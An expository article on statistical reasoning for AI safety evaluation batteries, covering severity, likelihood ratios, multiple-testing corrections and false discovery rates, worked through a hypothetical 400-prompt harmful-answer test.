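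A severity of 0.98 does not mean that the claim has a 98% probability of being true. Critics such as the philosopher Colin Howson think this is a fatal weakness, because a claim that was very improbable to begin with can pass a severe test and remain improbable. Their example is medical tests for rare diseases. Spanos replies that "Joan has the disease" is an event in a population whose disease rate is known, whereas a statistical hypothesis is about an unknown constant, and that error rates describe procedures, never hypotheses. This reply answers the charge that severity is a miscalculated probability, but it offers little to a reader who wants to know how likely the flag is to be right.

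### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* compares two specific harm rates by asking how much more probable the observed count is under one than under the other. For k harmful answers to n prompts, and harm rates p₁ and p₀, it is

(p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − k).

The number of orders in which the harmful answers could have come is the same for both rates and cancels. For 15 in 400, with 4% against 2%, the ratio is

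2^15 × (0.96/0.98)^385 ≈ 32,768 × 0.000357 ≈ 12.

Each harmful answer doubles the likelihood ratio for a rate of 4% over 2%, and each harmless one lowers it by about 2%. The full result, with its 15 harmful answers, therefore favors 4% over 2% by about 12 to 1. Likelihoodists, the best known of whom is the statistician Richard Royall, hold that this ratio is all the evidence the result provides about those two rates.

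| Harmful answers in 400 | Severity of "above 2%" | Severity of "above 3%" | Severity of "above 4%" | Likelihood ratio, 4% against 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 6 to 1 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 12 to 1 |
| 25 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.98 | 15,000 to 1 |

All three counts trigger the same flag. A reader who knew only that the test had flagged the candidate could still calculate a ratio of 22 to 1, because a model at 4% triggers the flag 73% of the time and a model at 2% does so 3.3% of the time. That ratio is nearly four times too strong for a count of 14 and hundreds of times too weak for a count of 25, so publishing the flag without the count discards most of this information.

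The likelihood ratio also avoids Cox's difficulty with the two instruments, as Cox noted. The coin toss gave each instrument the same probability of being used whatever the true value was, so that probability cancels. Cox gives another reason for unease about methods that add the probabilities of results more extreme than the observed one. He imagines two null hypotheses, each of which gives an observed value of 2 a probability of 5%. Higher values are impossible under the first hypothesis and have a combined probability of 5% under the second. The p-values are 0.05 and 0.10, so the second hypothesis looks more compatible with the observation. Cox found it hard to see why it should, since the two hypotheses differ only on values that nobody observed.

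However, a likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so its value depends on the alternative chosen. The count of 15 favors 3% over 2% by about 8 to 1 and 6% over 2% by only 1.5 to 1, but it favors 2% over 10% by more than 5,000 to 1. The count can't favor any rate over 2% by more than about 12 to 1, the ratio for the best-fitting rate, which is the observed 3.75%. Cox therefore distinguishes two problems. Someone who wants to know which of two populations the data came from has strong reasons to use only the likelihood ratio. But when the question is whether the data are consistent with a single hypothesis, the ratio can't be calculated because there is no alternative to compare.

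Neither severity nor the likelihood ratio gives the probability that the candidate's rate is 4%. A Bayesian calculates that by multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio. If the laboratory had thought 2% and 4% equally likely, a likelihood ratio of 12 to 1 would leave it 92% sure of 4%. If it had started at 20 to 1 against 4%, it would end at about 37%. Cox notes that statisticians generally agree on this calculation when the starting odds are known frequencies. *Statistics, Foundations of*, an encyclopedia article, likewise reports that the non-Bayesian schools accept it in such cases. They object when the starting odds are only somebody's opinion.

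### Why "not flagged" is not "shown safe"

If the candidate had given 13 harmful answers and passed, the likelihood ratio would still favor a rate of 4% over 2% by almost 3 to 1. The result would be evidence of a hazard, but too weak to trigger the flag.

For a pass, the claim of interest is that the harm rate is no higher than some figure, and its severity is the probability of a *higher* count at that figure. All of the counts below pass the test:

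| Harmful answers in 400 | Severity of "at most 2%" | Severity of "at most 3%" | Severity of "at most 4%" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 450 to 1 for 2% over 4% |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 13 to 1 for 2% over 4% |
| 13 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 3 to 1 for 4% over 2% |

A count of 8 is an observed rate of exactly 2%. It is good evidence that the true rate is no more than 4%, but poor evidence for the claim the laboratory would like to make, that the rate is at most 2%, because a model slightly over that limit would often give 8 or fewer harmful answers. The "at most 2%" claim passes with a severity above 0.95 only if the count is 3 or fewer, and the rule-out test would also clear the candidate then.

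Mayo (2019) states in *Severe Testing* that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if the person who kept it did little that could have refuted it. The *fallacy of acceptance*, as Spanos calls it, is taking a lack of evidence against a hypothesis as evidence for it. According to Mayo's comments on the exchange with Fisher, Neyman, the founder of inductive behavior, also sometimes read single results as evidence. He used a test's power after the data were in to judge when a failure to reject was evidence that any discrepancy was smaller than some value.

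In an example from Spanos, 50.3% of 2,000 newborns are boys, and the null hypothesis is that the long-run share of boys is 50% or less. The p-value is 0.394, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis. But the claim that the share is at most 50% passes with a severity of only about 0.4. The lowest upper limit that passes with a severity of 0.90 is 51.73%. The usual human ratio of 105 boys to 100 girls is a share of 51.2%, which is below that limit, so the data do not rule it out even though the test did not reject the null hypothesis. Spanos also describes the result as evidence that the share is *above* 51.73%, but this does not follow. The calculation supports 51.73% as an upper limit, and by the same method the claim that the share exceeds it would have a severity of 0.10.

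The clean result on the 400 nerve-agent requests gives the claim "at most 1 in 10,000" a severity of only 0.04. The likelihood ratio favors the tolerated rate over a rate of 0.4% by about 5 to 1, but over 0.1%, ten times the tolerated rate, by only 1.4 to 1.

Kaur uses the same ratio to compare a clean result with a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts, both are weak evidence for telling a harm rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%. A clean result favors the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and one harmful answer favors the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1. For more common harms, a clean result favors 0.5% over 1% by almost 14 to 1. Even one harmful answer favors 0.5% by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five on average. A single harmful answer can therefore be evidence for a lower rate, but it still shows that the model can produce the harm, just as drawing a black ball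 shows that the bag contains one.

### Whether the other 39 tests matter

The calculations so far have used only the 400 prompts. The candidate also took 39 other tests, and the people reading the results may have noticed this one because it was the worst of the forty.

Likelihoodists say that this makes no difference to what the 15 harmful answers show about the candidate's harm rate. If the tests are independent, the probability of all 40 results is the product of 40 separate probabilities, and 39 of them are the same whether this harm rate is 2% or 4%. Those 39 cancel, so the ratio is still 12. It would be 12 even if the laboratory had published only its most extreme result, because the chance that the other 39 would be less extreme than this one multiplies the probability by the same factor under both hypotheses.

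Error statisticians hold that the other tests matter if someone selected the result because it was extreme. The procedure was then "run 40 tests and report the worst", and severity depends on what that whole procedure would have produced. Suppose for simplicity that all 40 tests have the design of the 400-prompt test and that the candidate is exactly at the limit on every one. At least one test would then give 15 or more harmful answers 48% of the time, so the claim that the true rate on the worst test is above 2% would have a severity of about 0.52 instead of 0.98. If the laboratory had chosen this test as the one of interest before seeing any results, the severity would still be 0.98.

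Searching through many results doesn't always weaken the evidence for what is found. Mayo and Cox (2006) contrast hunting for a significant result with searching for the cause of a known effect. When hunting for significance, there may be no real effect to find, and a longer search is more likely to produce a significant result by chance. A known effect must have a cause, so there is something to find.

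Suppose a model keeps repeating a distinctive false statement, and the laboratory knows that the statement came from one of 40 training data sources. It checks each source for a match. The true source always matches, and each of the others has a 1.6% chance of matching by accident. If exactly one source matches, it must be the true one, because the other 39 have been ruled out. In the battery, 39 passes do not strengthen the evidence from the single flag in this way, because the laboratory had no guarantee that any of the 40 properties was hazardous.

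Likelihoodists have a good reply about the hunt, which is that the error statistician has changed the question. The ratio of 12 to 1 is about one named property. Whether there is a hazard *somewhere* in the battery is another matter, and the likelihood ratio can handle that too. Compare the hypothesis that exactly one of the 40 properties has a 4% harm rate, with each equally likely to be the one, with the hypothesis that all 40 are at 2%. Suppose the candidate passed the other 39 tests. A pass has a probability of 27% at a rate of 4% and 97% at 2%, a ratio of 0.28. The ratio for a hazard somewhere is the average over the 40 places it could be:

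(12 + 39 × 0.28)/40 ≈ 0.6.

The battery as a whole thus slightly favors "no hazard anywhere", by a little under 2 to 1, while the flagged test alone favors a hazard by 12 to 1. These results do not conflict, because the candidate passed on most of the properties where a hazard could be. Likelihoodists can also show that such ratios rarely mislead. If all 40 properties are at 2%, the battery's ratio in favor of a hazard averages exactly 1 over many repetitions, so it reaches 12 or more in at most one repetition in twelve.

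That guarantee holds only for rivals that someone specified without looking at the data. Error statisticians can point out that a rival made up afterward will always fit the data well. After the test, somebody could propose that the candidate was bound to give harmful answers to exactly these 15 prompts and to no others. The data would favor this over an ordinary 2% harm rate by nearly 10^29 to 1, and a similar hypothesis would be available for any set of answers, including those of an acceptable model. A likelihoodist answers that the data do support the odd hypothesis, but that nobody had any reason to believe it beforehand. This is consistent, but it relies on prior opinion to protect against being fooled, and the likelihood ratio was supposed to keep prior opinion separate from the evidence. Error statisticians do not count a result as evidence against a hypothesis if the method was certain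 to produce apparently strong evidence against it even if it were true.

Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that anyone who accepts Cox's point about the two instruments, together with another widely accepted principle, must also accept the *likelihood principle*. This principle conflicts with the error statisticians' position because it holds that, once the data are in, error rates have no bearing on what the data show about the unknown quantity within the chosen statistical model. Many textbooks present Birnbaum's result as a theorem. Mayo argues that his proof is circular, and that one can condition on the instrument actually used and still calculate error rates for that instrument. She acknowledges that not everyone accepts her refutation, and some of the statisticians who commented on it when she published it in 2014 did not.

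Birnbaum was unhappy with his own result, and by 1975 he was calling it "the monster of the likelihood axiom". He wanted a measure of evidence that also controlled error. He proposed that any such measure must rarely indicate strong evidence for one hypothesis over a rival when the rival is true, and must do so much more often when the first hypothesis is true.

A likelihood ratio of 12 to 1 meets Birnbaum's condition on a single test chosen in advance. A model with a true rate of 2% produces a ratio that high 1.6% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 4% does so 64% of the time. If the laboratory instead takes the worst of 40 results, a candidate with a true rate of 2% on every property will produce at least one ratio that high almost half the time. The condition would then require a higher count before anyone called the evidence strong. A likelihoodist would object that the evidence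 is equally strong in both cases, because the candidate's answers to the 400 prompts are the same.

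## Correcting for the number of tests

With 40 tests at a 5% false-alarm rate, a candidate that is acceptable on every property triggers two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, it passes all 40 with probability 0.95^40, or about 13%, so it has an 87% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. It would trigger exactly one 27% of the time, and four or more 14% of the time.

Statisticians call the 87% the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false rejection of a null hypothesis in a family of tests. A *family* is a set of tests whose errors are counted together because one claim or decision depends on them. The *per-family error rate* is the expected number of false rejections in the family. *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) explains that the two rates are almost equal for a few tests and diverge as the number of tests grows.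 With three tests at the 5% level, the family-wise rate is 14.3% and the per-family rate is 0.15. With 100 tests, they are 99% and 5.

A correction for multiple testing lowers one of these rates by demanding stronger results from each test.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the error rate the laboratory accepts for the whole family by the number of tests. For 40 tests and a family-wise rate of 5%, a test is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and 40 × 0.00125 is 0.05. On the 400-prompt test, the candidate would be flagged at 19 harmful answers instead of 14. It gave 15, with a p-value of 0.016, so it would pass.

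(The Šidák correction solves 1 − (1 − α)^40 = 0.05 instead and gives 0.00128. It assumes independent tests and hardly differs from Bonferroni.)

Two other common procedures start by ranking the p-values. Suppose a battery of eight tests gives the p-values below, with the candidate's 0.016 ranked third.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
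| 1 | 0.003 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |
| Flags | 6 without correction | 1 | 2 | 5 |

*Holm's procedure* starts by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/8. If the p-value is within that limit, the test is a flag, and the next smallest is compared with 0.05/7, then the next with 0.05/6, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit, and that test and all the remaining ones are passes. Here it stops at 0.016, which is above 0.05/6 (0.00833).

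Holm's limits get looser, but the family-wise error rate stays at 5% or less. Suppose the model is acceptable on five of the eight properties. Before its first false rejection, the procedure can have removed at most the three real hazards, so at least five tests remain and the limit is at most 0.05/5 = 0.01. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the five acceptable properties to give a p-value of 0.01 or less, which has a probability of at most 5 × 0.01 = 5%. The same argument works for any number of real hazards. Holm flags everything that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

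The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls a different quantity, the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections in a family. The share counts as zero when there are no rejections. Suppose the laboratory flagged every test with a p-value of 0.031 or less. If all eight properties were acceptable, it would expect 8 × 0.031 ≈ 0.25 false alarms. It has five flags at that cutoff, so a cautious estimate of the false share is 0.25/5, or 5%. At a cutoff of 0.045, the estimate is 0.36/6, or 6%, which is too high. The procedure uses the largest cutoff that keeps the estimate within 5%. This is equivalent to finding the lowest row in the table whose p-value is within its limit, then flagging that row and every row above it. The p-value of 0.027 is therefore flagged even though it is above its own limit of 0.025, because the p-value in the row below is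 within its limit.

### What the guarantees cover

Bonferroni and Holm keep the family-wise error rate at 5% or less, regardless of how many hazards are real or how the tests depend on one another. The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg applies when the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

If no hazard is real, any flag is false, so the false share is either zero or 100% and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Benjamini–Hochberg then protects as well as Bonferroni does. The two methods differ when many hazards are real. Suppose the candidate has 32 hazards that their tests are certain to detect and is acceptable on the other eight properties. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the 32 certain flags raise the limit for the next p-value to 33/40 × 0.05, or about 0.041. The chance of at least one false alarm among the eight is then 29%, yet the false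 discovery rate is only 1%, because one false alarm is a small share of 33 flags. A laboratory that wanted a mostly correct list would be satisfied with this, but an engineer working on one of the eight acceptable properties might not be.

None of these procedures gives the probability that a particular flag is false. In the table above, Benjamini–Hochberg flags the candidate's p-value of 0.016, but it would not if the other seven p-values were all above 0.05. Bonferroni would flag the same 15 answers in a family of three tests but not in a family of four.

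A 5% false discovery rate is an average over many batteries. In a single battery with five flags, the share of false ones must be a multiple of 20%. Flags near the cutoff are more likely to be false than those well past it. The chance that a particular flag is false also depends on how common real hazards are, which none of the procedures described here takes into account.

### Tests that err together

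The 87% figure applies to independent tests. If the 40 tests were instead copies of one another, an acceptable candidate would trigger all 40 flags 5% of the time and none the other 95%. The family-wise error rate would therefore be 5%, but the expected number of false alarms would still be 2, because expected numbers add up whether or not tests are independent.

In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, Rubin (2026) calls the independence formula, 1 − (1 − α)^k for k tests, the upper bound of the family-wise error rate. That is true for tests that tend to err together, but not for every kind of dependence. If false alarms on some tests made others less likely, so that exactly two of the 40 tests always flagged an acceptable candidate, the rate would be 100%. The Bonferroni correction would be valid in both cases, but for 40 copies of one test it would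 be much stricter than necessary, cutting a 5% error rate to 0.125%.

Tests in real batteries are usually partly correlated, because they use the same prompts or compare the same models. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Four models make six pairs, and a 5% test on each pair would give a family-wise error rate of 26.5% if the pairs were independent. Over 2,000 simulated evaluations, the rate was 19.2%. It was lower because each pair shares a model with four of the other five. When one model happens to do badly, it looks worse than all three others at once, so false alarms are concentrated in fewer evaluations. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%. A single test of whether all four models are equal had a rate of 5.2%, but a rejection from that test shows only that some difference exists.

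Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models, whose accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1% on 1,497 real questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed at the 5% level before correction, and three still did after Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was borderline, because a second, equally defensible analysis gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the limit of 0.0033.

*Resampling* methods estimate the dependence between tests from the data, which makes them less conservative than Bonferroni's correction. Suppose the laboratory gives the same prompts to the candidate and to its predecessor. If the two are equally harmful, it makes no difference which answer came from which model. A computer can swap the two models' answers at random, prompt by prompt, recalculate every comparison in the family, and record only the largest difference, measured in standard errors. Thousands of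 repeats give the distribution of the largest difference that chance alone would produce. The laboratory flags only the observed differences that exceed 95% of these. Swapping a prompt's answers in every comparison that uses them preserves the dependence. The cutoff is close to Bonferroni's when the tests are nearly independent, and close to the cutoff for a single test when they are nearly identical. The Westfall–Young procedure swaps answers this way. The Romano–Wolf procedure also relaxes the cutoff after each rejection, as Holm's does.

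These methods suit comparisons between models. The 400-prompt test compares the candidate with a fixed limit of 2%, so there is no second model to swap answers with.

Arawjo compared eleven strategies, one of which was to apply no correction, on simulated evaluations with 3 to 20 models or prompts and 15 to 1,000 items. The error rates below come from simulations with no real differences. Power is the share of runs in which the strategy separated the truly best option from all the others.

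| Strategy | Family-wise error, pass/fail data | Power, pass/fail data | Family-wise error, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

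The corrections for family-wise error in the table differ in power by about two percentage points. A sixth, the Friedman–Nemenyi test from older machine-learning practice, did much worse on pass/fail data, with a power of 7.8%. Benjamini–Hochberg has more power because it controls the false discovery rate, which is a weaker guarantee, and Arawjo includes it only for reference. Its error rate looks as low as the others' because, when there are no real differences, it also controls the family-wise rate.

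Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 items or more and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using the logical relations among hypotheses. If models A and B truly differ, a third model can't be equal to both, so after one rejection among the three pairs, at most one of the other two null hypotheses can still be true. This helps when a laboratory ranks models. For a battery of 40 different properties, Shaffer's procedure reduces to Holm's, because a real virology hazard has no logical bearing on whether the candidate is acceptable on child safety.

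Arawjo prefers Shaffer to the otherwise recommended Romano–Wolf when any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, because resampling can then let the error rate rise above its limit. Many tests for serious harm produce fewer than five harmful answers, so the methods that would recover some of the lost power are unreliable for them.

### The price in missed hazards

The examples so far have treated a false alarm as the error to avoid. Lowering it from 5% to 0.125% per test makes the other error more common. Suppose that a test's result follows a bell curve. A 5% false-alarm rate puts the cutoff 1.64 standard errors above the acceptable limit, and a hazard that the test detects 80% of the time shifts the average result by 2.49 standard errors. Bonferroni moves the cutoff to 3.02. The average result for that hazard now falls about half a standard error short of a flag, and the detection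 rate drops to 30%. (On the 400-prompt test, where counts are whole numbers, it drops from 80% to 34%.)

Suppose the candidate has four real hazards among the 40 properties, each of the size its test was designed to detect.

| | 5% per test | Bonferroni, 0.125% per test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false alarms, acceptable candidate | 2 | 0.05 |
| At least one false alarm, acceptable candidate | 87% | 5% |
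| Detection rate for each hazard | 80% | 30% |
| At least one of four hazards missed | 59% | 99% |
| All four hazards missed | 0.2% | 25% |

Without correction, the laboratory will probably miss at least one of the four hazards, but it will almost certainly detect another and have a reason to look further. With the Bonferroni correction, it will detect none of them in one battery out of four.

Holm's method hardly helps with this many tests, because even after three rejections its limit is only 0.05/37, or 0.00135. Benjamini–Hochberg does somewhat better, detecting each hazard about 39% of the time, but that is still less than half the rate without correction. Only more data avoids the trade-off between false positives and missed hazards. Restoring an 80% detection rate at Bonferroni's limit would require about 2.4 times as many prompts per test.

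Correcting for the number of tests reduces false alarms but misses more hazards, which is a bad trade for a screening battery. A missed hazard may be released with the model, whereas a false alarm only requires a second look. But second looks take work, and staff who investigate two false alarms on every acceptable candidate may stop taking flags seriously.

### Which tests form a family

The calculation treated all 40 tests as one family. Someone else might group the eight cyber tests together, count all of the year's batteries as one family, or split the harmful-request test into its 112 combinations of policy area and language. Each choice gives a different limit, and there is no formula for choosing among them.

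Mark Rubin, a psychologist at Durham University, argues that whether to correct for the number of tests should depend on the claim being made. He first made this argument in a 2021 article and developed it in the papers already mentioned. He sorts claims by the test results needed to make them.

Some claims need only one rejection among several tests, such as "the candidate is worse than its predecessor on at least one of these 40 tests." Each test gives the laboratory another chance to make the claim wrongly, so the laboratory should correct for the number of tests to control the family-wise error rate. Statisticians call this kind of procedure a union–intersection test.

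A claim may instead need *all* of the tests to reject, which is called an intersection–union test. For example, a laboratory might use 40 rule-out tests to claim that "the model's harm rate is below the limit on every one of these 40 hazards". If the claim is false, the harm rate is at or above the limit on at least one hazard, and the laboratory can make the claim only if the test for that hazard errs. The chance of that error is at most 5%, so the claim needs no correction.

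Last, a claim may rest on *one named test*, such as "the candidate's harm rate on the 400 prompts is above 2%". Only that test can reject its null hypothesis, so its false-alarm rate stays at 5% (3.3% for this test) however many others the laboratory runs. Rubin says this holds even for millions of such claims from the same dataset, and lists more than twenty earlier writers who agree that each test's error rate does not rise.

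*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) reaches the same result about "any" and "all" claims for software companies, which test a change on some users before releasing it to everyone. A company must lower the significance level of each test if it wants to claim that at least one measure of success improved. It can leave the level unchanged if it wants to claim that none of several measures became unacceptably worse, but it must plan for more power, since one unlucky test is enough to block the claim. The need for more power matters for release rules that require every test to be passed.

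Rubin objects that researchers correct for a claim they never make. He cites a review by García-Pérez of 109 articles in two psychology journals. All 109 articles used corrections but then interpreted each test separately. Rubin also gives the example of an experiment on study habits that applied a significance threshold of 0.025 to two outcomes. Students who kept to one topic at a time expected to learn more than those who mixed topics (p = 0.003), but the mixed group did better on the test (p = 0.048). The researchers reported that they had not replicated the second effect, which their first experiment had found. Had they treated the two outcomes as separate questions, both would have been significant at 5%. Summarizing the 2021 article in *multiple testing*, Rubin writes that researchers should not worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking."

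Rubin goes too far in saying that a corrected test supports only the joint claim that a difference exists somewhere, and not a claim about any particular outcome. If one test reaches a p-value of 0.001 in a family of 40, the laboratory can reject that test's null hypothesis and still keep the chance of any false rejection in the family at 5% or less. Correction requires stronger evidence for each individual claim than a separate test would. This may be unnecessary, but it is not a logical error, and Rubin allows researchers to choose a stricter limit for a single test.

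### The case against routine correction

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known argument against correction in his 1990 article *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*. Correction guards against the possibility that every apparent effect in a study is due to chance. Rothman thought this was a poor starting point for studying nature, which is full of real effects, and he found it odd that a finding should become less believable because the investigator also looked at something else. He argued that scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong, because they would miss real effects if they never followed a false lead.

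The assumption that Rothman rejected is more plausible for a release candidate than for a study of disease. A small update to an acceptable model may well be acceptable on all 40 properties, in which case every flag is false. His point about leads applies better here, because a flag in a screening battery is a lead that the laboratory can check by rerunning the test.

Sander Greenland, also an epidemiologist, argued in 2021 that whether to correct should depend on the goal of the analysis and the harm each kind of error does. Correction makes sense when false alarms are the worse error. In a search for a drug's side effects, it can do harm because it makes real side effects harder to detect. A flagging test is similar, because correction makes it easier for the candidate to pass.

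Choosing the family of tests also gives the laboratory a way to remove an inconvenient flag. If the candidate had given 19 harmful answers on the 400-prompt test, the p-value would be 0.00056, which is below Bonferroni's limit of 0.00125 for a family of 40 tests, so the result would be flagged. If the laboratory then added 60 tests that no model ever fails, the limit would fall to 0.0005 and the candidate would pass with the same answers. Anyone who accepts a laboratory's correction therefore has to know when and why the laboratory chose the family.

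In 2012, Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima proposed adjusting the estimates themselves, using a multilevel model that pulls each result toward the average of similar results. The Bonferroni correction instead leaves the estimates unchanged and requires stronger evidence to call them significant. The amount of pulling, known as *partial pooling*, depends on how much the true values seem to vary compared with the noise in each result.

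Suppose the laboratory has results from 40 similar tests of 400 prompts each, with an average harm rate of 2%. The standard error for one test at that rate is 0.7 percentage points. If the true rates vary between tests with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best estimate of a test's true rate lies 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.7²), or 34%, of the way from the average to the observed rate. The candidate's observed rate of 3.75% then gives an estimate of 2.6%, with a range of about 1.8% to 3.4%, so most of the apparent excess was probably luck. If the true rates vary more widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the fraction is 82% and the estimate is 3.4%, with a range of about 2.2% to 4.7%. The flag then looks much more serious.

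The other 39 tests thus help to interpret this one by showing what harm rates are typical, which is a better use of them than dividing 0.05 by 40. However, the method needs comparable results. It would suit tests of the same kind of request in seven languages, but not a mix of virology scores and rates of political bias, which have no sensible average. It can also hide a rare, severe problem. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an observed harm rate of 10% would shrink to an estimate of 4.7%. An analyst who estimated the variation from all 40 results would get less shrinkage, but a single extreme property among 39 ordinary ones would still look milder than it was.

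Mayo, whose objection to reporting only the worst of many tests came up in the previous section, gives the strongest reply to the opponents of correction. Rubin illustrates her position with a researcher who runs 20 tests, finds that only the thirteenth is significant and reports only that one. Mayo calculates the error rate over the whole search. When there is nothing to find, the search gives at least one false positive 64% of the time, so she concludes that the reported 5% is not the actual error rate. Rubin answers that the researcher made no claim about the set of 20, and that the thirteenth null hypothesis was tested only once, with a 5% chance of false rejection. He says comparing the two rates is like calling one brand of pregnancy test an inflated version of another because its error rate is higher. He grants that hiding the other 19 results may still mislead people about the scientific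 question, but says it doesn't change the error rate of the thirteenth test.

Both percentages are correct, but they describe different long runs. An engineer who watches the thirteenth test on every release will see a false alarm on 5% of acceptable models. Someone who reads only the laboratory's announcements, which report whichever test came out worst, will read about a false alarm for 64% of acceptable models. Rubin's division works well as long as the test was chosen before the results came in. If the laboratory chose it because of its result, the announcement may say "test 13 got worse", but the laboratory would have said the same about any other test that had come out significant. For someone reading the announcement, the claim is then equivalent to "at least one of the 20 tests got worse".

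### Three things a laboratory might say

Suppose each of the 40 tests compares the candidate with its predecessor, and the laboratory announces that something got worse. A rejection on any one test would have been enough for that announcement, so the laboratory should correct for the number of tests. If it used a 5% threshold for each test without correction, it would announce a decline for 87% of candidates that had not changed at all. With Bonferroni or Holm, it would do so for at most 5%. If the laboratory plans only to investigate the flagged results, it can skip the correction and report that it found three flags and expected two by chance.

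The claim that test 17 got worse needs no correction if the laboratory had a reason to single out that test beforehand, such as having retrained the model on the material it covers. If the laboratory noticed test 17 because it had the lowest p-value, it should either correct for 40 tests or publish all 40 results, so that readers can see what it chose from. The size of the decline and its likelihood ratio are the same in both cases.

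*No test showed a problem* is harder to classify because its meaning depends on the type of test. If the 40 tests were rule-out tests and the candidate cleared every one, the laboratory has an "all" claim and needs no correction. If they were flagging tests, the laboratory has rejected no hypotheses, and the error to worry about is a missed hazard. Correction makes this error more likely because it makes each test easier to pass. Without correction, a candidate that is acceptable on all 40 properties passes every test 13% of the time, and a candidate with four hazards does so about 0.03% of the time. Passing all 40 tests therefore favors the acceptable candidate by about 500 to 1. With Bonferroni, the rates are 95% and 24%, so the same result favors the acceptable candidate by only 4 to 1.

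## Estimating how many flags are false

How many of a battery's flags are false depends partly on how common real hazards are, so correcting for the number of tests is not enough to estimate it.

Doctors have the same problem with rare diseases. Dethier's *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* gives an example in which one person in a thousand has a disease and the test is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the person has it. Of 100,000 people chosen at random, 100 have the disease, and 95 of them test positive. Another 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy people also test positive, so someone who tests positive has only a 1.9% chance of having the disease. People often put the chance at 95%, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

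In the *screening model* of testing, hypotheses are like patients. For a battery of evaluations, each tested property is a patient, a real hazard is the disease, and a flag is a positive result. The *base rate* is the share of tested properties that have a real hazard.

### From the base rate to the share of false flags

Suppose the candidate has real hazards on 4 of the 40 properties, a base rate of 10%. With a detection rate of 80%, the laboratory expects 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 true flags. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it expects 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false ones. It therefore expects five flags in total, 36% of them false.

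For a base rate b, a false-alarm rate α and a detection rate d, the share of false flags is

α(1 − b) / (α(1 − b) + d × b).

The top line is the chance that a property is acceptable and gets a flag anyway. The bottom line adds the chance that it is hazardous and gets one. With α at 5%, the formula gives:

| Base rate | 80% detection | 50% detection | 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 71% | 80% | 91% |
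| 5% | 54% | 66% | 83% |
| 10% | 36% | 47% | 69% |
| 25% | 16% | 23% | 43% |
| 50% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

Weaker tests produce fewer true flags without producing more false alarms, so a larger share of their flags is false. Too little data therefore lets hazards through and makes flags less reliable.

A stricter threshold reduces the share of flags that are false, but it can also cause the laboratory to miss most of the hazards. With the Bonferroni correction and a base rate of 10%, only 3.6% of flags would be false, but the laboratory would detect an average of 1.2 of the four hazards instead of 3.2.

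The calculation also divides properties into two kinds, acceptable ones with a 5% chance of a flag and hazardous ones with an 80% chance. On the 400-prompt test, only a model right at the 2% limit has a flag rate near 5%. A model with a 1% harm rate would give 14 or more harmful answers less than once in 10,000 runs. If most acceptable properties are well within their limits, fewer flags are false than the table indicates.

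### Estimates for medical journals

In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis applied this reasoning to science in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (Schimmack and Bartoš, 2023) describes two of his scenarios. In one, half of the tested hypotheses are true and the studies have 80% power, so about 6% of the significant results are false. In the other, there is one true hypothesis for every five false ones and power is only 20%, so 56% of the significant results are false. These percentages are *science-wise false-positive rates*, the share of positive findings that are false across a whole field or a laboratory's whole output. Ioannidis also allowed for bias, which adds more false results.

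Ioannidis had assumed his base rates, and most of his critics assumed different ones. Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, tried to estimate the rate from data. Their program searched the abstracts of all 77,430 papers that five major medical journals published between 2000 and 2010 and collected 5,322 p-values. They used only the values below 0.05, because journals mostly publish significant results.

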